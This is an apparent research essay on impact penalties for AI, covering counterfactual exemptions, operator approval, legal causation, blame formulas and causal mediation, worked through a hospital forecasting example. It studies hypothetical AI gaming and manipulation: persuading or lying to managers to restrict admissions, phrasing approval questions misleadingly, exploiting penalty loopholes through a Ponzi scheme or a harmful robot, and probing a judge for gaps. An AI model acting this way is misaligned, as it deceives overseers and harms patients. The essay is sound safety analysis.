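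The penalty therefore ignores whatever people normally do after a lucky pick. Whether the AI or the random system chose the stock, the owners buy it, get rich and perhaps buy a boat. But if the AI could attach a letter to its recommendation and used it to persuade the owners to sabotage rival companies, the penalty would count the sabotage, because people who get lucky with a random stock rarely do that. Exempting the output channel would have excluded the sabotage from the penalty, because the owners would do the same if the random system had typed the same letter.

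Armstrong and Levinstein use an announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. The announcement would be a dangerous goal, since an AI could bring it about without making anyone rich. In their scheme, though, it only selects the comparison worlds. The AI is off in those worlds, so the announcement is a reasonable sign that the owners got rich. If an AI forced the owners to make a false announcement, the resulting world would differ from the comparison worlds, and the penalty would rise.

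A hospital could announce at the end of each month whether the forecast was accurate. When the AI is off, a random system sends a plausible number in the same format, and staff plan around it because they can't tell it from the AI's forecast. In the months when this number is right, the staff have done about 20 units of sensible rostering. At μ = 1, the three accurate options score as follows.

| Option | Message exempt | Accurate result exempt |
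|---|---|---|
| Plain accurate forecast | 9 | 9 |
| Accurate forecast with a discouraging note | 9 | −9 |
| Accurate forecast, plus restricted admissions | 11 | −169 or lower |

The discouraging note now lowers the score, because staff do 2 units of work instead of the 20 in the comparison world. Restricting admissions replaces 20 units of rostering with 200 units of turning patients away, a difference of at least 180. The plain forecast scores highest of the three when μ is above 1/90, and it beats silence when μ is below 10. This range is far wider than any the reaction weight allowed, and the designer doesn't need a separate deduction for discouraging notes.

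Part of this success comes from assuming that lucky months are otherwise ordinary. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that advice can make someone rich by causing a market crash. If many of the lucky ways to get rich involve a crash, the comparison worlds contain crashes too, and the AI's penalty for causing one is smaller.

The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose that without the AI, the hospital restricts admissions in 2% of months. A random forecast is right in 5% of ordinary months but in 50% of months with restrictions, when patient numbers are steadier. Among the months in which the forecast proves right, the share with restrictions is

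(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Restrictions are therefore about eight times as common in the comparison worlds as in the average month. With a rarer result, the distortion could be much greater. Armstrong advised against extreme goals, which an AI could use to hide large effects of its own, and against results with a probability below about 1 in 10,000, because "odd events start happening". This probably excludes a cure for cancer, since a random message is much less likely than that to contain one.

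The formula also applies only when the announcement is made. If the AI's advice fails one time in twenty, the penalty doesn't count whatever happens that time. A designer would need a second comparison, between worlds where the AI failed and worlds where the random system failed.

### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong had also looked for a way to avoid exemptions. In *high impact from low impact* (2015), he wrote that an output channel "feels like cheating" and proposed using two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein later named Alice and Bob. In the example, an asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Each AI's score depends only on what happens in worlds where the other is off.

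If Bob is off, the laser has the wrong y-coordinate and misses whatever Alice does. Alice therefore gives the correct x-coordinate, because doing so changes almost nothing in the worlds that affect Alice's score. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser destroys the asteroid. Two AIs that share a job can have a large joint effect that neither penalty counts, and here the designers intend that.

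Neither AI's penalty exempts what people do. If Alice also sent the laser's crew a letter persuading them to do something harmful, they would act on it even if Bob were off, so Alice's penalty would count what they did.

A commenter showed how to split the answer to a yes-or-no question into two messages. The designer picks a puzzle that AIs can solve and people can't, with an answer that doesn't matter and is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob answers the puzzle. Alice reports only whether the puzzle and the real question have different answers. People learn nothing about the real question from either message alone, but they can work out its answer from both. A hospital could use this method to find out whether it will need an extra ward.

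Alice's score depends only on the worlds where Bob is off, even if Alice knows that Bob is on. The trick therefore doesn't fail if the AIs figure it out, as some commenters expected them to.

Another commenter found a more serious problem. The asteroid hits Earth in those worlds, so an AI could start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and recruit only people who won't want their money back before the impact. The fraud makes no difference to these investors in the worlds that determine the AI's score, but in the real world the laser destroys the asteroid and they lose their savings.

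The scheme also fails if the two AIs can observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine robots that walk around and meet. Each robot sees that the other is on but has to act as if it were off, so it has to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and nobody can predict what it will do. Alice could also build a robot that aims the laser correctly if Bob is off and does something terrible if Bob is on. Bob would in fact be on, so the robot would do the terrible thing, but Alice would be scored as if Bob were off.

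Armstrong tried to rule out such robots in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015). The robot's instructions could mention natural categories such as nuclear war, but not artificial ones such as "nuclear war if and only if Bob is on". A second condition was that switching Bob on must not change the probability of anything in the instructions by more than a factor of about 100. This limit is not safe for nuclear war, as was conceded in the comments, because it would allow a rise from 0.1% to 10%. Armstrong was "not sure the idea is sound".

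A hospital that used the scheme every month would have this problem even if the AIs never met. Suppose each AI can see from hospital records that staff acted on the right answer ten months in a row. If the other AI had been off, this would happen by luck only about one time in a thousand.

### Pink paint

Armstrong's exemptions require someone to specify a message or a result in advance. A simpler rule would exempt everything that follows from completing the task. In Filan's Pink Car test, this rule would remove the AI's reason to deceive the owner, because it exempts people's noticing the color. Yudkowsky objects to the rule with the example of the AI that paints all cars pink. The AI might use paint made of tiny self-copying machines that keep copying after the job is done. Their spread also follows from the painting, so the rule would exempt it too.

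The obvious difference is that people welcome only one of the consequences. But Yudkowsky argues that if the AI can tell which consequences people welcome, a side-effect penalty loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

Yudkowsky considered exempting only typical consequences from the penalty, a test that might not depend on values. For example, most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the color, while very few fill the world with copying machines. His counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant. People would want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown released some.

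This objection also applies to conditioning on a result, because that method exempts whatever typically accompanies success. Suppose the exempt result is that the plant has closed, and 30% of shutdowns leak radiation when the AI is not involved. An AI that prevents every leak lowers that probability to zero, and the penalty counts this as a change. Similarly, if hospital staff usually panic at a high forecast, an AI that worded its forecast more calmly would be penalized for preventing the panic.

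Penalties may depend on values anyway. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. The designer has to use human values to say that deaths matter more than orbits. Naiff and Goel think the designer needs fewer values for this than for a complete account of what is good, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is right can still agree that it is a large change. A cautious designer could count a change as large if anyone considers it large.

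That seems right as long as the penalty only has to measure size. But patients and managers who agree that new rosters and restricted admissions are both large changes could still disagree about which to exempt. An exemption therefore brings back the disagreements that measuring size was supposed to avoid.

### Asking the operators

Yudkowsky's fallback is to let people make these judgments. The operators could approve a short list of consequences, such as cured patients feeling healthier, and the AI would minimize the rest. The measure could also sort a plan's effects by size, without distinguishing good from bad, so that the operators hear about every large one before the AI acts. Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* also allows for consulting people when an AI has to grind wheat to make bread. Grinding is irreversible, but the task requires it, so the AI should go ahead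 or perhaps ask first.

In the hospital example, the AI would report that its plain forecast will probably lead staff to change their rosters. If the operators approve and the penalty ignores those changes, the plain forecast scores 9 at μ = 1. The discouraging note also scores 9, because preventing approved reactions does not raise the score. Restricting admissions still scores −189 unless the operators approve that too.

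*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out how an agent should choose its questions. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, and it leaves the last group alone until it has permission.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot first drops questions that couldn't affect its plans, such as whether it may move a box that is never in its way. This leaves the carpet, the door and two boxes. If it can ask about only two of these, it works out how much worse than the best alternative each pair could turn out to be, given the least convenient answers. It then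 asks about the pair with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and that the user's answers are reliable. A powerful AI may also have far too many effects to ask about. Yudkowsky imagined ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. They would never reach a dangerous effect that was 1,000th on the list. Sorting the list by size helps only if dangerous effects are large according to the measure. The false tip to the Philadelphia police might have been far down the list, since its expected effect was a few hours' work.

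The operators' approval is also a human reaction to the AI's output. If they approve restricting admissions, that option scores 11 at μ = 1, two points more than the plain forecast. An AI that writes its own questions therefore has a reason to ask whether the hospital may "smooth demand" rather than whether it may turn patients away.

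## When a person's act is their own

An operator who approves "smoothing demand" without learning that it means turning patients away hasn't really chosen to turn them away. This suggests that the penalty could ignore what people do freely and with the relevant facts, and count what they do because the agent threatened, deceived or confused them.

Turner saw the need for a distinction like this in the post on clinginess, which compares two cases. In the first, the machine forces Hugh at gunpoint to break a vase. In the second, it does something and Hugh then decides to break the vase "for some reason". Turner asked for a "non-value-laden" way to tell these apart, didn't find one, and became less hopeful that a concise one exists.

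### Threats and missing facts

The gunpoint case is probably the easier of the two to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one, which the victim then rationally takes. Hugh may therefore be thinking clearly when he breaks the vase, so a test for coercion has to look at what the machine did to his options.

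An AI might tell a hospital's managers that it will delete the patient records unless they restrict admissions, or that the hospital will run out of beds unless they open a ward. Either message may leave the managers only one acceptable choice, but the AI creates the bad consequence only in the first case. A threat, unlike a warning, makes one of a person's options worse than it would have been in the baseline. A side-effect penalty already has a baseline for this comparison, and "worse" can mean worse by the person's own preferences. The designer doesn't have to share those preferences, so this part of Turner's challenge looks manageable.

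"With the relevant facts" is harder to define, because the designer has to decide which facts a manager needs, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The designer could avoid this judgement by calling a decision informed if learning all the remaining facts wouldn't change it, but hardly any decision would pass that test. For example, managers who open a ward because of a forecast of 300 patients might have kept it closed if they had known that only 280 would come.

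A person's act also isn't necessarily their own just because the AI told them the truth. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you from flying and tells you about real recent crashes. An AI with access to all of a hospital's records could probably find true facts to support almost any decision.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

Criminal courts have a similar rule. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of responsibility. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the rule in English criminal law, describes how the House of Lords applied it in *Kennedy (No 2)*. The defendant had supplied drugs to a user, who injected them and died.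 The court treated the injection as the user's own voluntary and informed decision, so the supplier had not caused the death.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions a later person's act must meet to break the chain of causation in English and American law. The person must be a responsible agent, which excludes small children and people who are insane or very drunk. They must control their own movements and act without being coerced. They must also be highly culpable, usually because they intend the harm, and the defendant must not have supplied their motive.

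In the hospital example, a penalty that copied this list would have the strange effect of ignoring a theft but counting sensible rostering. If a thief reads in the forecast that a ward will be empty next month and robs it, the thief's own motive and high culpability break the causal chain. The chain doesn't break when managers change the rosters, because the forecast gave them their reason and they aren't culpable at all.

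Courts ask whether a person's act was their own only after somebody has suffered harm, and nobody prosecutes a forecaster for a forecast that led to a good roster. That isn't a fault in the law, but it means a designer can borrow only the part about free and informed choice, which has worked poorly even in court.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that it is odd to treat an addict craving the next dose as a model of free choice. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. The refusal was about as deliberate as a decision can be, yet the court held that it did not break the chain of causation. A police officer who fires at a suspect and kills the hostage held in front of him doesn't break the chain either, even though the officer's act can be voluntary enough to make the police liable for negligence.

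A more recent case, Field, depended on what the victim knew. The defendant stood to inherit from the victim and had secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening the defendant encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and he died. The trial judge told the jury that the decision to drink was informed only if the victim knew that the defendant meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* agrees with the result but disagrees with the reasoning because the victim knew what whisky was.

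The Field test would be useful for AI systems because it checks whether people know what the advice is for. Managers who restrict admissions on an AI's recommendation lack important information if they don't know that restrictions raise the AI's accuracy score. But an AI could pass this test by mentioning its score somewhere in the recommendation, and managers might agree anyway.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked how strong a push the first person gave. If a slight stimulus was enough, the act mostly belongs to the second person. If it took an extreme one, the act belongs to the first person as well. In Wallace, a woman poured acid over a former lover, who was left in constant pain and later obtained euthanasia in Belgium. He had asked for it calmly, after medical assessment, so on Hart and Honoré's formula his choice might look like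 a break in the chain. On Feinberg's view it clearly isn't, because only the ruin of his life brought him to it. (The jury did not convict her of murder, only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.)

Feinberg added that the more expectable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. That seems right for acid attacks, but it would penalize a forecaster for being trusted, because if staff reliably act on accurate forecasts, their reaction is highly expectable. A forecast of 300 patients also influences staff strongly, because it gives them a very good reason to open a ward. Feinberg's test measures the strength of an influence, and good reasons can be as strong as improper pressure.

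### Chatbots in court and in a developer's rules

American courts are hearing cases about harm that users did after talking to chatbots. The best known, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. According to Tech Justice Law Project, the complaint alleged that the app's characters manipulated him for months and that his death was the predictable result of the defendants' conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let the wrongful death claim and several others proceed in May 2025. That ruling means only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether his own act broke the chain of causation.

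Other cases may get further. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court has grouped twelve cases in which plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. Two more suits concern a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. In April 2026, the judge in the federal case refused to pause it while the state case went on.

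California's test for causation may make these claims easier to bring. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, cites decisions holding that a defendant causes a harm if it was a "substantial factor" in it. A user's free choice and a chatbot's encouragement could both be substantial factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this test circular and vague, which makes it a poor model for a penalty formula. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law blogger Eric Goldman warns that early wins such as the one in Garcia may give plaintiffs false hope.

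The case closest to the thief in the hospital is a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it could not have known what the shooter planned. Both this argument and the Garcia complaint's claim that the death was predictable concern foreseeability. None of these rulings settles whether a user's free and informed act is enough by itself to relieve the company of liability.

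The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it does directly than for harm that comes about through the free actions of a third party. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to somebody who later breaks into a house. Harm through third parties still counts, and Claude should also weigh how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect. The constitution also offers a rough check for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

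A model can weigh factors like these case by case. A penalty has to turn them into numbers.

### Blame and intention as formulas

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, provide some numbers. To find how much an agent is to blame for an outcome φ, they compare its action a with an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

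degree of blame = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The first line measures how much more likely the action made the outcome. The second reduces the blame if the alternative had a higher cost to the agent. Here c is cost, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less cost matters. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, Bob's blame for Tom's death is small. The agent's final degree of blame is the highest that any alternative gives.

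Suppose the probability of restricted admissions is 0.6 after the hospital AI's attempt at persuasion and 0.02 after a plain forecast, so δ is 0.58. If we treat the two lost points of accuracy as the cost of the alternative and set N at 20, the degree of blame is 0.58 × 18/20, or about 0.52.

The managers' freedom affects this calculation only if it makes them harder to persuade, which lowers δ. For the plain forecast that raised the chance of an extra ward from 0.4 to 0.9, δ is 0.5, nearly as high. The formula applies only to outcomes that somebody has already called bad, so a designer can't use it to decide which of the two to discourage.

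Under the formula, an agent also has an excuse if others would have brought about the same result. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army is certain to succeed, Jones bears no blame for the outcome. Likewise, an AI would bear no blame for persuading the hospital to restrict admissions if it was certain that a rival's system would otherwise do so.

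Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention is more promising. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is what makes the action worth taking. To test this, we fix the outcome at the value the action would give it, whatever the agent does, and see whether some alternative becomes at least as good. We also check that fixing fewer outcomes would not have been enough. In their example, a man plants a bomb to kill his cousin and inherit. He intends the cousin's death, because he would not plant the bomb if the cousin were going to die anyway. But he doesn't intend the death of the cousin's lunch companion, since knowing that she would die anyway would not stop him from planting it.

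We can run this test on the hospital at μ = 1, leaving human reactions out of the score.

- **Restricting admissions.** The forecast with persuasion scores 11 and the plain forecast 9. If the hospital were going to restrict admissions anyway, the plain forecast would be just as accurate and would also score 11. The AI therefore intends the restrictions.
- **Changing the rosters.** The plain forecast scores 9 and silence 0. If staff were going to change the rosters anyway, silence would still score 0. The AI doesn't intend the new rosters.
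- **Discouraging staff.** The forecasts with and without the note both score 9, so the AI gains nothing from discouraging anyone and doesn't intend to. But if the penalty counts every reaction, the note scores 7 and the plain forecast −11. If staff were going to ignore the forecast anyway, both would score 7, so now the AI does intend to discourage them.

A penalty that counts all reactions creates the intention behind the discouraging note, while the accuracy score creates the intention to restrict admissions.

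The answers depend on how the designer sets up the test. In the first case, we compared persuasion with the plain forecast. Suppose we compare it only with silence, and describe the outcome by two variables, admissions and accuracy. Fixing admissions no longer makes silence the better choice, because an AI that sends nothing has no accuracy, but fixing accuracy at 12 is enough by itself. The AI then counts as intending only to be accurate, with the restrictions as a by-product. Adding a third variable, for whether anyone sends a forecast, restores the first answer.

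Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model in this way, and they apply the point to Turner's question. Someone at gunpoint whose only feasible action is to obey did not intend what they did, but they did intend it if the model includes the option to refuse and die. The formula works from a given list of options, so someone has to decide which options to include.

### Signs of manipulation

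Most people would call it manipulation if an AI, to raise its own score, talked managers into restricting admissions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation, but identified four features that existing definitions draw on.

An AI has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if it behaves as though it were planning to influence them. The influence is *covert* to the extent that people don't know how the AI is trying to change them, and it may also cause *harm*. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion mainly by its covertness. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

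| Output | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accurate forecast | No | No | No | No |
| Discouraging note | Only if the penalty counts reactions | Same | Yes, if it hides the reason | Yes, if staff needed the forecast |
| Open argument for restricting admissions | Yes | Yes | No | To patients |
| False report of a gas leak that closes wards | Yes | Yes | Yes | To patients |

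A penalty that counted only influence with all four features would include the false gas leak but not the open argument. Without the covertness requirement, it would include both. Either version requires a judgment about harm, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that deciding which changes in belief or behavior are harmful depends on values and will be politically fraught. Counting all intentional influence, harmful or not, would avoid that judgment, but they object that it would condemn a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. The system would be useless if it did not try to influence students, and students can consent to the influence. A penalty that counts all reactions to a forecast has the same problem.

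Covertness is also an imperfect sign of manipulation, though it looks easier to measure. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider it a good proxy that sometimes fails. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that users may misunderstand the system, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. They add that many systems may already count as covert because even their designers don't fully understand them.

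Intent is hard to identify in a language model because the model has no explicit list of goals to inspect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI's intent from its designers' aims, its users' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects. In the hospital, the designers and staff wanted only a forecast, so the first three methods would miss the AI's reason for restricting admissions. Using foreseeable effects would catch that reason, but would also treat the rosters as intended.

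### The breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a swing voter, whom Filan calls Charlie, whose breakfast decides an election. Nobody threatens Charlie or lies to him, and he knows what he ate. But he doesn't know that breakfast affected his vote, and he wouldn't accept it as a reason for voting as he did. If an act is informed only when people know everything that influenced it, few votes in any election would be informed.

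Counting only predictable effects favors an AI that understands Charlie badly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address a similar case, in which a doctor never reads a drug's safety warnings and a patient dies of a side effect. They judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading the warnings. A designer could likewise judge the AI by what it ought to have known. But it's unclear how much a cook ought to know about a customer's politics, and an AI that studied how every breakfast affected every vote would be more worrying than one that didn't.

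Courts have a better rule for this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is not liable for harm that results from a freakish coincidence unless they used the coincidence as a means to the harm. The legal maxim is that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Under this rule, an AI is free to serve biscuits because Charlie likes them, even if it foresees that Bob will be elected as a result, but it is responsible for Bob's election if it serves them to get him elected.

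Filan's doubts about the case concern effects that nobody intends. One variant, which he got from Armstrong, replaces the biscuits with a "mega-breakfast" that only this AI can make and that is more delicious and nutritious than any other. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after the mega-breakfast. Filan's instinct is that the AI should cook the normal breakfast, and he thinks this suggests that apricots were the right choice in the original case.

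That second step doesn't seem to follow. Many ordinary things, including biscuits, could swing an election that close, but the mega-breakfast would not exist without this AI.

Filan's concern about an AI that can tip many close decisions is harder to answer. Suppose the AI cooks breakfast for the deciding voter in each of 100 elections that would otherwise be coin tosses, and its menu happens to raise one party's chance of winning each election to 60%. That party now wins about 60 elections instead of 50, a shift twice as large as the 5 or so that chance alone typically produces. The AI may have chosen the menu only to provide good breakfasts, in which case a rule based on intention would count none of this shift. A rule applied to one voter at a time would count only a small effect on each.

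### Three rules in the hospital

To test these ideas on the hospital example, suppose that staff act freely and with the relevant facts when they follow a plain forecast, a true note of caution or an open argument. A misleading note or a lie leaves them uninformed. The table shows the scores at μ = 1 under three rules. The first exempts free and informed acts. The second counts them at 5% of their size, in the spirit of Anthropic's discount. The third counts only acts that the AI intends, using the score without human reactions to determine intention.

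| Option | Free acts exempt | Free acts count 5% | Only intended acts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accurate forecast | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Accurate forecast, misleading discouraging note | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Accurate forecast, true discouraging note | 9 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Accurate forecast, open argument for restricting admissions | 11 | 1 | −189 |
| Accurate forecast, lie that leads to restricted admissions | −189 | −189 | −189 |

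Exempting free acts from the penalty removes the AI's reason to mislead staff in either direction, which no single reaction weight achieved. It would also let an AI publish a cure for cancer, since patients who take it know what they are doing. But the AI then scores highest by openly arguing for restricted admissions. The managers who agree act freely, so the penalty doesn't count the effects on the patients they turn away, who have no choice in the matter. Testing whether the person who acts is free protects only that person, not others affected by the act.

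For free acts, the 5% discount equals a reaction weight of 0.05. The open argument loses, but the designer still needs a small deduction for discouraging staff.

If the penalty counts only intended acts, the plain forecast ties for the top score with no deduction. But most side effects are unintended, like the broken vase in the first example. Suppose a high forecast reaches the local newspaper, and frightened families buy up all the medicine in town. The AI gained nothing from the panic, so it did not intend it, and the penalty is zero. This rule would keep the AI from exploiting people but give it no reason to be careful about reactions it doesn't intend.

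All three rules also need a judge to decide whether an act was free, informed or intended, and an agent trained against that judge will look for its mistakes. Random mistakes don't matter much. Under the first rule, a lie scores −189 if the judge catches it and 11 if the judge takes the managers' decision for an informed one, so the lie beats the plain forecast only if the judge misses it more than 99% of the time. A category of influence that the definition leaves out matters more, because the judge misses it every time. In the experiments with simulated users, a filter that blocked lies about bookings still let a model learn to talk users out of booking. An agent trained on a penalty would look for such gaps in the same way, and the designer would learn of them only afterwards.

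Even a perfect judge of which acts are people's own would leave some of the largest effects uncounted. Suppose an AI truthfully reports that a bank is probably insolvent. Depositors who read the report withdraw their money freely, deliberately and with the relevant facts, and the bank fails within a day. Whether that is a disaster or a useful warning depends on much more than whether the depositors acted freely.

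The exemption also applies most fully to people who mean to do harm. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. If that is true, the gunman knew what he was doing and nobody forced him. A penalty that excluded free and informed acts would have counted the text of ChatGPT's answers but none of the deaths.

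## Separating the part of an effect that passes through people

Every score in the hospital example used a table that lists the direct effect D and the effect of human reactions H separately. A designer working with a real hospital would have to work out both without such a table. Statisticians call this kind of problem causal mediation, and AI researchers have recently extended the statistical methods for it to cases where several agents keep responding to one another.

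### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, Pearl imagines giving it to a patient who takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find the effect that passes through aspirin, he imagines withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

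The same method works when the response comes from a person. In one of Pearl's examples, a firm is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, so it needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react.

Let Y(a, r) be the outcome when an agent takes action a and people respond in way r. We write 0 for doing nothing, and r(a) for the way people would respond to a. Then

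total effect = Y(a, r(a)) − Y(0, r(0))

direct effect = Y(a, r(0)) − Y(0, r(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, r(a)) − Y(0, r(0))

Suppose the hospital's AI can also order medicine, and sends an order along with its forecast. Staff respond to the forecast by opening an extra ward. The penalty tracks how many more patients the hospital treats that month.

| | Ward stays closed | Staff open the ward |
|---|---|---|
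| AI does nothing | 0 | 6 |
| AI sends the forecast and orders medicine | 4 | 30 |

The direct effect is 4 patients, because the existing wards can use some of the medicine. The indirect effect is 6, because a new ward can treat only a few patients without the medicine. These add up to 10, but the total effect is 30. The other 20 patients get treatment only if the hospital has both the ward and the medicine. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls this remainder the mediated interactive effect.

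Sometimes the remainder is the whole effect. In Turner's game, the vase breaks only if the machine pushes it within reach and Hugh then hits it, so when it breaks, the direct and indirect effects are both zero.

Pearl proved that the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total if we measure one of them by starting with both changes in place and undoing one. If the ward is open and the medicine has been delivered, taking away the medicine means the hospital treats 24 fewer patients, and adding the indirect effect of 6 gives 30. If we instead close the ward and keep the medicine, the hospital treats 26 fewer, and adding the direct effect of 4 also gives 30. So the staff's part of the effect is either 6 or 26, depending on which change we make first. The order makes no difference only when the two routes don't interact.

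The choice of formula matters even to a designer who has already decided not to count human reactions, because two reasonable ways of leaving them out can lead the AI to act differently. One of Turner's formulas has people behave as if the AI had acted while the AI does nothing, and it would penalize the AI for 24 patients. A formula that has the AI act while people behave as if it hadn't would penalize it for 4. With an accuracy score of 10 and μ = 1, the AI scores −14 under the first formula and stays silent, but it scores 6 under the second and sends the forecast.

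### Estimating the two parts

People's responses are rarely certain. Suppose, as before, that a manager would open the ward with probability 0.4 without the forecast and 0.9 with it. If nothing else connects the manager's decision to the number of patients, Pearl's formulas become weighted averages:

indirect effect = 6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 3

direct effect = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (30 − 6) = 12

total effect = (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 30) − 0.4 × 6 = 25

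The direct effect is larger than before because the ward would have been open 40% of the time anyway, and the medicine is much more useful when the ward is open. The remaining 10 patients are again due to the interaction.

The condition about other connections often fails. If the manager tends to open the ward in months when many people are ill, the hospital would have treated more patients in those months anyway, and a simple average would wrongly attribute those extra patients to the ward. If somebody has recorded how many people were ill each month, Pearl's method can correct for this by comparing months with similar numbers of ill people.

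Experiments don't fully solve the problem either. Even if a researcher randomized both whether a manager sees the forecast and whether the ward opens, the researcher couldn't tell which of the managers who saw the forecast would have opened the ward without it. Pearl credits this point to Robins and Greenland, who noted that a researcher would have to test the same people twice, with and without the treatment. That is seldom possible with real people but easy with simulated ones if the random seed stays fixed.

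### An AI and a clinician who respond to each other

The hospital AI acts once and the staff respond once. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies longer exchanges in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressor drugs and mechanical ventilation. A clinician then accepts or replaces the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital sooner.

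Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. E might still have been no better for the patient than C. Recommending E might have helped only by prompting the clinician to step in and choose something else.

Pearl's method extends to cases like this by following the effect along chosen paths and blocking the others, but this gives odd results over several rounds. Suppose a clinician takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition, whatever the AI recommends. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition, and so change when the clinician takes over. The obvious version of the method leaves this out because it blocks the first treatment's effect on the patient. If we unblock it, the method can count an effect as passing through a clinician who never overrides the AI.

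Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid both errors by comparing three versions of events. In the first, the AI recommends E and everyone responds as they would. The second is what actually happened after the AI recommended C. In the third, the AI makes all its actual recommendations, starting with C, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first version. The effect through the clinician is then

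P(patient survives in the third version) − P(patient survives in the second version)

For a patient who died, the second term is zero.

To calculate the first term, we need to know how the same patient would have fared with the same luck. The researchers prove that even experimental data can't settle this when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. They therefore add an assumption called noise monotonicity. It treats each event as the result of its known causes plus luck, and requires that more luck never leads to a lower result, whatever the causes were. Somebody has to choose the ordering that defines "lower", even for things like the eight treatments, which have no natural order.

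Any decision process of this kind fits some model in which the assumption holds, so records of what happened can't show that the assumption is false. Two designers who chose different orderings could fit the same records equally well and still disagree about how much of the effect passed through the clinician.

The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of the clinician's trust in the AI. They then looked for cases where changing a single decision would have raised the chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points, and found 9,197 such changes. At a trust level of 0.6 out of 1, almost 40% of the changes to the AI's decisions would have raised the chance of survival by more than 75 points through the clinician's responses alone. When the clinician trusted the AI completely, the effect through the clinician fell to zero, as it should, but the older path-based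 method still gave a positive estimate.

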